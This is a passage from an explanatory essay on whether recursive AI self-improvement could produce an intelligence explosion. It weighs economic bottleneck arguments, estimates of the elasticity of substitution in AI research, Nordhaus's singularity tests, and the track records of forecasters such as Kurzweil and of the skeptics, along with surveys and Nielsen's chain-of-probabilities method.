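The corrections in the second and third rows favor the skeptics, and both are probably needed to some degree, since surveys tend to exaggerate and research takes more than labour. The last two rows would put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold yearly progress but use the lower one. "Not yet" seems the most likely answer for the period up to mid-2026, but an average over 16 points is a poor guide to how strong the loop is now.

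OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the company finds the agents increasingly useful, but also that research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is falling and the loop needs a larger gain per point.

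Even a loop that crossed the threshold could stall soon after. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect larger gains on tasks where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, than on tasks where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

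The loop might also improve AI in only a few respects. The "narrow" capabilities it needs, those useful for improving algorithms, could grow quickly while the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly questions whether general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research was automated. He observes that the industry once aimed for general intelligence but has lately concentrated on coding and AI research.

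A system that became superhuman only at improving training code might help someone build the all-round ultraintelligent machine Good had in mind, though it would not be one itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use, and that its progress would then spread to other fields.

### "Starting to happen"

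Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Three months earlier, *When AI builds itself* used the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet." Both statements are defensible if Amodei meant only that AI now helps to build AI. Cunningham and colleagues complain that people use the term inconsistently, and note that its loosest definition could apply to almost any technology in history.

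OpenAI made a more specific claim on 6 September, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because their agents also did well on the defined parts of a project and badly on the rest.

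In the same month, 22 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. This doesn't conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which concerns how strong the loop has been so far. If the extrapolations are right, AI could also take over the 30 days of deciding what to try in the 100-day project. The 30 days of experiments would remain, so the project would go 3.3 times as fast. Any further speedup would require shorter experiments.

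## Would the economy and the physical world hold back a superintelligence?

A superintelligence would have to wait for more than experiments. Making almost anything takes inputs such as ideas, energy, materials, equipment, permits and customers. According to the bottleneck argument, when none of these can replace the others, production can go no faster than the slowest one, however fast a superintelligence thinks.

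Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far less time to design than to test and prepare for production. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an infinitely fast designer would have saved only two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, and most of that time was spent testing it and preparing to make it.

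Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the institute behind the Extropians mailing list, made the argument in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He did not doubt that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence. But he expected a superintelligence to work mostly at the pace of slower organizations, because it would need money, people's cooperation and the results of experiments. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change would be faster than ever before but without a sudden break. He allowed that physical change could come quickly if advanced robots and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) arrived before the superintelligence did.

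### When one task stays slow

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalized the argument in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). In their model, output depends on many tasks, and more of one task is of limited use without more of the rest. When machines get better at some tasks, those tasks become cheap, and spending shifts to the ones that are still slow. William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s using the example of a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to play a piece as it did in Beethoven's day.

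Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, because each farmer produces so much more. It has also shrunk to about 1% of the American economy, so doubling its productivity again would hardly raise national income. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth ultimately depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is why they stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

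Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each done by a tenth of the workers, and every product needs all ten in equal amounts. If machines then do nine of the tasks infinitely fast, all the workers move to the tenth. That task now has ten times as many workers, so output rises tenfold but no further.

This example assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are called substitutes, and a plentiful one can take over from a scarce one. When it is below 1, they are called complements, and the scarce one puts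 a ceiling on output however plentiful the other becomes. The ten-task economy has an elasticity of zero.

According to Tadepalli's formula, if machines do a share α of the tasks infinitely fast and the elasticity is σ, output can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. The last column of the table uses the elasticity that Tadepalli assumes for AI research.

| Share of tasks made infinitely fast | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
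|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 130,000-fold |

World income per person has grown about fifteenfold since 1820. If an economy automated 90% of its tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, income could grow by far more than that, even though the remaining tasks would still limit output. A skeptic therefore has to show that the limit is low, which requires estimating the elasticity and how many tasks machines will leave to people.

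### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

AI research may be limited by the computing power available for testing ideas. A million artificial researchers might make up for a shortage of it by choosing and designing their experiments better, or they might produce a million ideas that have to wait to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so the paper measures how much more of it the companies used per employee.

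They got two incompatible answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so by this measure more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

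Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, a laboratory buys a hundred times as much of it per researcher, and the laboratory's largest model takes a hundred times as much computing to train as before. Purchases of raw computing power have responded very strongly to the price, with an elasticity of 2. But each full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and each researcher can still run the same number of them. The elasticity for experiments is therefore zero, because the laboratory hasn't replaced any of them with extra researchers.

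The right measure depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. Whitfill and Wu account for researchers extrapolating from smaller tests, but assume AI systems are no better at it than people. A superintelligence that could predict a large model's behavior from a tiny one would avoid much of the shortage.

The data are too limited to show which of the two answers is right, because there are only 27 observations and the companies didn't publish how much computing they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments each company could run constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings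 inconclusive.

Tadepalli borrows the elasticity of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, and tries values from 0 to 0.83. The borrowed figure is for tasks in general, while "computing power" in Tadepalli's model means only the machines that artificial researchers run on. The three numbers differ partly because they measure different things.

Tadepalli combined the elasticity with five other uncertain quantities and drew 200,000 sets of values from their plausible ranges. In 49% of the sets, AI software kept speeding up its own progress without more computers or human researchers. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what researchers have published so far.

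An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion in this model because the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking. Tadepalli calculates from METR's data that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. By the central estimates, new tasks become automatable about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. Even if the elasticity were zero, the ratio would be about 1.35, which helps explain why learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

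Learning how fast AI systems become more efficient at tasks they can already do would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Tadepalli's central estimate of that rate is only 1.07 times what an explosion requires. Without such gains, a fixed number of computers must be divided among more and more tasks, and automating another task doesn't add researchers. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it can't rule out the shortage that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

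### Tests for an economic singularity

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US productivity growth had slowed, although one might expect growth to be picking up if information technology were about to make the whole economy take off. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of innovation. In the United States it grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. The spread of the internet brought a partial revival after 1994, which had faded by 2004. Gordon sees no sign of a singularity in this record. He thinks electricity, running water and the combustion engine transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once.

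In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) formally tests for an economic singularity, which he defines as a boundary beyond which growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. He starts by observing that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Production also needs labor, energy and natural resources, so he asks whether cheap information can replace them.

Nordhaus looked first at what people buy. If demand is elastic, people will buy more than twice as much information when its price halves, and the fastest-improving industries will come to dominate the economy. If demand is inelastic, the money people save will go to things that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing care. A revised version of the paper (Nordhaus 2017) reports results for 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. Products whose prices fell fastest tended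 to take a smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have expected. The revision adds that elastic demand could speed growth up but could not make it unlimited, because that requires elastic substitution in production.

On the production side, Nordhaus simulated an economy in which the labor supply stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth accelerates even at a constant pace of innovation, because improving capital gradually replaces labor. Nearly all income eventually goes to capital, but wages also rise faster and faster because total income grows so much. Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from the model and looked for them in American data.

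| Measure | Expected as a singularity approaches | Did the data agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | no |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | yes, but slowly |
| Prices of capital goods | fall faster and faster | no |
| Capital per unit of output | rises | no |
| Information technology's share of capital | rises | yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth | speeds up | no |

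Robin Hanson noted in his post *Failed Singularity Model* that the economy passed two of the six tests, and that the best estimates on the other four had the opposite sign. Even the two passes give little support to people who expect a singularity. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the tests suggest that no singularity will arrive before 2100.

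The tests measure how well past technology, such as spreadsheets and industrial robots, could replace other inputs. None of it could do a whole job, so the estimated elasticity is weak evidence about a machine that could do everything people do. Nordhaus discusses Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who wrote in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet expected productivity to keep rising at an unremarkable pace. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could really do all that.

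### How growth looked before earlier jumps

Hanson has a more general reason to think that a sudden change could follow a smooth record. In "Economics of the Singularity", a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he divided economic history into three long periods of roughly exponential growth. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years since industry took over. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with the move to farming and 60 times faster with the move to industry. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

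An economist in the farming era who looked for signs of a coming jump in growth would have found none. An economy that doubles every 900 years grows by about 3% over a forty-year career, and there would have been no upward trend from which to predict the steam engine. A jump may hardly show in national figures even after it has started. British mills used more than ten times as much cotton in 1830 as in 1780, but economic historians estimate that income per person rose by only about half a percent a year over those decades.

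The failures that Nordhaus and Gordon found are thus weak evidence against a future jump, but better evidence against the claim that a smooth acceleration has been under way for decades.

Hanson's pattern is also weak evidence that another jump is coming, because it includes only two jumps and the earliest growth rates come from rough guesses about prehistoric populations. It doesn't resolve the bottleneck argument either. For an economy to double every three weeks, its factories, power stations and mines would have to double that quickly too, unless nearly all the new output were things like software that need very little equipment.

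### More code, few more products

In programming, AI has increased activity much more than output. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

If both percentages described the same projects, Amdahl's law could account for the gap. Making one part of a job 2.8 times as fast makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast if that part took about 36% of the time. Programmers also test, review and decide what to build, so 36% is a believable share for writing code. The download figures suggest a different bottleneck, that people may not want much more software than they already have.

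American companies are taking up AI steadily rather than explosively. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, covers Census Bureau figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same survey question. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. This measure counts a firm that drafts a few letters with a chatbot the same as one that has handed most of its work to agents, so it could miss a large change in how much work AI does.

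Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Most of the three years they looked back on came before the coding agents of 2026, so the survey is better evidence of how slowly firms change than of what current AI can do.

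### Delay or a lasting limit?

Believers reply that a bottleneck only delays an explosion, because people work to remove it. The development of the Covid vaccine also supports this reply. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. In 2020 governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that normally run one after another. The companies still had to wait for volunteers to be exposed to the virus, but these changes cut the total time by more than three-quarters.

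Electric power took longer to raise productivity. American factories could buy electricity in the 1880s, but many owners at first just replaced the steam engine that drove all their machines with one large electric motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and redesigned their buildings to suit the flow of work.

A shortage of computing power could ease as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, which make the AI better still. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although most of their spending still comes from investors. This loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, because it has to wait for construction, which people can block. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects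 in the first three months of 2026.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects an explosion in technology, followed by an "industrial explosion" in which industry expands faster and faster. It allows for a lag of a few years before extra research produces better technology. Its forecast of technological progress assumes that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort, based on labor's share of research spending, and that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other research inputs is 1. Under these assumptions, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort about 126-fold, before any allowance for duplicated work. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, research effort would grow only 3.3-fold, however long one waited.

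Laboratories could measure the elasticity for AI research directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of the extra staff, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

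Small changes would be hard to interpret, though. Suppose labor and computing power start with equal weight. Doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Having a thousand times as many researchers doubles research effort in the first case and multiplies it by 266 in the second. No company can hire a thousand times as many people for a trial, but a company with enough computers could give one team a thousand times as many AI agents without changing the team's budget for experiments.

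In the wider economy, gathering the evidence would mean tracking the same measures for years. If software releases and downloads catch up with the growth in code as firms reorganize, the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found was a delay, like the forty years it took to redesign factories around electric motors. If the amount of code keeps multiplying while releases level off, and a growing share of software budgets goes to testing and review, programming has reached a limit that cheaper code can't remove. A few years of data could still mislead, because a factory owner who made the same comparison in 1900 would have concluded that electricity was of little use.

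## How well have the forecasts of both sides held up?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Skeptics often say that the singularity is always a few decades away, and the best-known forecasts partly support this claim.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | by 2000 | wrong |
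| Moravec | 1988 | computers powerful enough for human-level AI | before 2010 | right about the power |
| Vinge | 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Moravec | 1998 | human-level AI | by 2040 | open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | a machine passes the Turing test | by 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | the singularity | 2045 | open |

Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers passed that figure by 2002, but nobody had software that could make them think. Ten years after his first forecast, Moravec gave a new date for human-level AI that was thirty years later than the original one.

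Kurzweil hasn't postponed his forecasts, though he may well be wrong that the singularity will come in 2045. Thirty years ahead, he chose 2029 as the date for a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. That date is now three years away. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, his 2024 book keeps 2045 for the singularity and calls the Turing test forecast too cautious, because an AI already had to understate its abilities to pass for a person.

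### Is it always twenty years away?

A few famous forecasters are a poor sample. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. But forecasters favored dates 16 to 25 years ahead, the range chosen for human-level AI in 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work sound important without much risk that he will be proved wrong during his career. Still, "always twenty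 years away" is an exaggeration, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, Kevin Kelly's name for the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Religious longing therefore doesn't seem to explain the dates people predict, though it may explain some people's interest in the singularity.

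The paper's most striking conclusion, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for forecasts based on "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's unexplained intuition, as a list of experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were therefore counted as experts for some forecasts and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

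AI Impacts (2015) had already grouped the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong repeated his count for each group.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The preference for dates a couple of decades away survived the correction, but it is strongest among people who chose to work on AGI, who presumably wouldn't have if they had thought it hopeless. AI Impacts also cleaned up the data and found that the median forecast since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. It also found that surveys produce dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting forecasts are more eager to publish them.

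These failures show that people are bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, not that it is far off. Someone who says every year that it is twenty years away will be wrong until the year that becomes true. Forecasts made between 2005 and 2015 that put it 16 to 25 years away gave dates between 2021 and 2040, so most of them haven't failed yet.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", work that mainly needs time and money, but can't predict insight. Managers can roughly estimate when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level AI required deep insight into the brain. Enlarging neural networks and correcting their faults looks much more like grind, so recent extrapolations may deserve more trust than those of the 1960s, unless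 the next step needs an idea that nobody has had.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil has also made many predictions for nearer dates, which give him a track record. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning only a few years late, for a total of 86%. He marked 17 partly correct and three wrong. He repeated the 86% figure to Fortune (2017) and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss.

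Other graders have been much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited nine volunteers to grade 172 statements about 2009 from the same book, and a second group graded them separately. Volunteers later graded 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer had cited to support the 86%.

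| Grader | What they graded | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

The graders don't agree on how many predictions the book contains. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 and gave himself a score of 94%. The count affects the score because a bold claim often comes with a safe one. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts that as two predictions must give him half credit for being right about local roads, while a strict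 grader who counts it as one gives him none.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets, clipped music players to their shirts and wore hearing aids that contained processors. John Rennie replies in IEEE Spectrum that the same passage has people wearing at least a dozen computers, linked in a network around the body. It would have been hard to find a dozen on one person, even counting credit cards with chips.

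The prediction about computers in clothing was already true in 1999, when people carried mobile phones and wore digital watches, if any device with a processor counts as a computer and a pocket counts as clothing. Rennie makes the same objection to Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2010, since smartphones were already on sale when Kurzweil made it. On an ordinary reading, the clothing prediction failed in 2009, although smartwatches have since made part of it true.

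Forecasts with numbers are easier to check, and Kurzweil made one in 2001. He wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year every year. At the later rate, people's expected remaining years would increase as they aged. Luu found that the gain when Kurzweil wrote was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Over the next decade, American life expectancy rose by less than two years. Kurzweil has explained that he meant the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth, but by that measure 65-year-old Americans gained little more than a year over the decade. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, so the forecast date moved back 18 years in about 15.

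Luu thinks Kurzweil goes wrong by collecting whatever fits an accelerating curve. That describes the life expectancy forecast well. But a low score isn't necessarily a bad one, since nobody knows how a sensible rival forecaster would have scored on equally bold predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right.

Kurzweil's mistakes are concentrated in certain areas. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality or convincing illusions of touch and presence. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. He expected machine translation and speech recognition to be in everyday use by 2019, and they were, although the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect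 it. Human-level AI, which he predicts for 2029, depends mostly on software, so his overall score may make that forecast look less plausible than it is. The score should still count fully against his predictions about longer lives.

### The skeptics' scorecard

Skeptics have made some accurate forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes two early forecasts among its five case studies. The scientists who organized the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, expected a small group to make a significant advance on the field's main problems in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the field's early successes would not lead to general intelligence. He was right about the methods of the time, and his forecast held for decades.

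Skeptics make fewer dated predictions than believers do, which gives them fewer chances to be proved wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running until 2050. He began grading them every year in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

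Other skeptics have often been wrong when they made testable claims about what machines can't do. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kurzweil had predicted a machine victory by 1998.

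Yann LeCun said in January 2022 that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were getting this right within about a year. Luu had given the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score for accuracy, which Caplan earned mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's midterm, and he bet that no AI would get A's on most of his exams by 2029, but two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

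Caplan's usual strategy is good because most dramatic forecasts fail, but it doesn't help anyone identify in advance the ones that will come true.

Forecasts from fitted curves haven't done better. Modis's limits on chips and internet use were wrong, as was the simple logistic curve that capped AI time horizons at a few hours. Fisher and Severini note in Modis's defense that he called his internet estimate notional rather than scientific. But if that excuses a skeptic's estimate, it is hard to fault Kurzweil for defining "computer" loosely.

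A few skeptical forecasts are still open. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, and judges mistook it for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The judges in Kapor's bet get two hours with each candidate, which gives them far more time to identify a machine.

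Hofstadter, who spent years attacking the idea of the singularity, has since changed his mind. In 2007 he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement. In a mid-2023 podcast interview, some months after ChatGPT appeared, he said his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing. He now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, though he couldn't say whether that meant five years or twenty, and he found the prospect terrifying and depressing.

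He changed his mind even though GPT-4's writing hadn't impressed him. That same summer, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* complaining that its imitation of his prose sounded nothing like him. Few people on either side have admitted a mistake so plainly, and his reversal shows how far recent progress departed from the expectations of someone who had thought about intelligence for half a century. It isn't evidence that machines can improve themselves without limit, because he has no special knowledge of that question.

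Large groups of forecasters have been too cautious as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

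That conclusion applies to test scores. An expert could greatly underestimate those scores and still be right that offices and factories will change slowly, as they did with electricity. But the conclusion does mean that a skeptic can't simply quote the median expert's date as the cautious estimate.

### What surveys ask

One of the few surveys with a question about the intelligence explosion itself was published in 2017. Its respondents, who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, read an argument that once machines do nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

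| Quite likely | Likely | About even | Unlikely | Quite unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 21% | 24% | 26% |

Half of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely to some degree, and 29% thought it likely. They answered more than five years before ChatGPT was released, so the results are useful as history but are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

Nearly all other surveys ask about human-level AI, the starting point of Good's argument. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 and got median dates between 2040 and 2050. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that people who think AGI is a silly topic probably don't answer questions about it.

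The wording of a question affects forecasts at least as much as who answers it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

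The newest figures vary just as widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Since the experts gave an 80% chance of it happening at all, and half that chance falls by 2050, their overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and their overall median date is later than 2050.

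In late July 2026, the combined user forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from differences in how AGI is defined. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system in the later Metaculus question has to pass a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car.

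None of these dates is for the singularity. Someone could accept 2032 as the date for human-level AI and still expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty, apart from better software.

### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, offers a way to get from one question to the other. He divides Vinge's scenario into three events. In A, people build a machine of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In B, such machines rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. In C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C needs B and B needs A,

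p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen thinks nobody understands minds well enough to justify a probability near 0% or 100% for any of these steps. In his view, a reasonable person could assign 10% to 90% to each of the first two and 20% to 90% to the last, which gives a combined probability between 0.2% and 73%. More moderate estimates give roughly 1% to 50%.

Suppose someone gives A a probability of 80%, B given A 40%, and C given B 50%, which makes the chance of a singularity 16%. If a laboratory built a human-level machine tomorrow, A would rise to 100%, but the chance of a singularity would rise only to 20%. The surveys of human-level AI all concern the step this person doubts least.

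The method makes people say which step they doubt, but its answer is no more reliable than its inputs. A commenter complained that Nielsen's reasoning would give a respectable probability to any fantasy we know little about, such as tea-cups in the sky. Nielsen replied that an astronaut could have taken a tea-cup into orbit, but that we know enough to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a very low probability. Few spacecraft have gone there, and engineers who count every gram would have noticed the extra weight. He would accept a tiny probability for the singularity from anyone who knew as much about why it can't happen.

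Adding steps can also lower the estimate. Another commenter proposed a step between B and C requiring that the machines take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen correctly answered that this changes nothing, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one, but in practice people don't adjust them. In the example, splitting the last step into two and giving each half a probability of 0.5 would cut the answer from 16% to 8% without any new evidence. To keep it at 16%, each half would need a probability of about 0.71.

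People also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance at each gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and each stage he survived was evidence that he was stronger than Silver had thought, so the later chances should have been higher. Similarly, if human-level AI arrives by 2035, AI research will have proved easier than many skeptics expect, and their estimate for the next step should allow for that.

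A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that human-level machines could transform the world, because people could copy them like any other software and run them faster. Suppose the person in the example thinks there is a 20% chance of this if B fails. This route adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2, or almost 10 percentage points, raising the chance of an unrecognizable world from 16% to about 26%.
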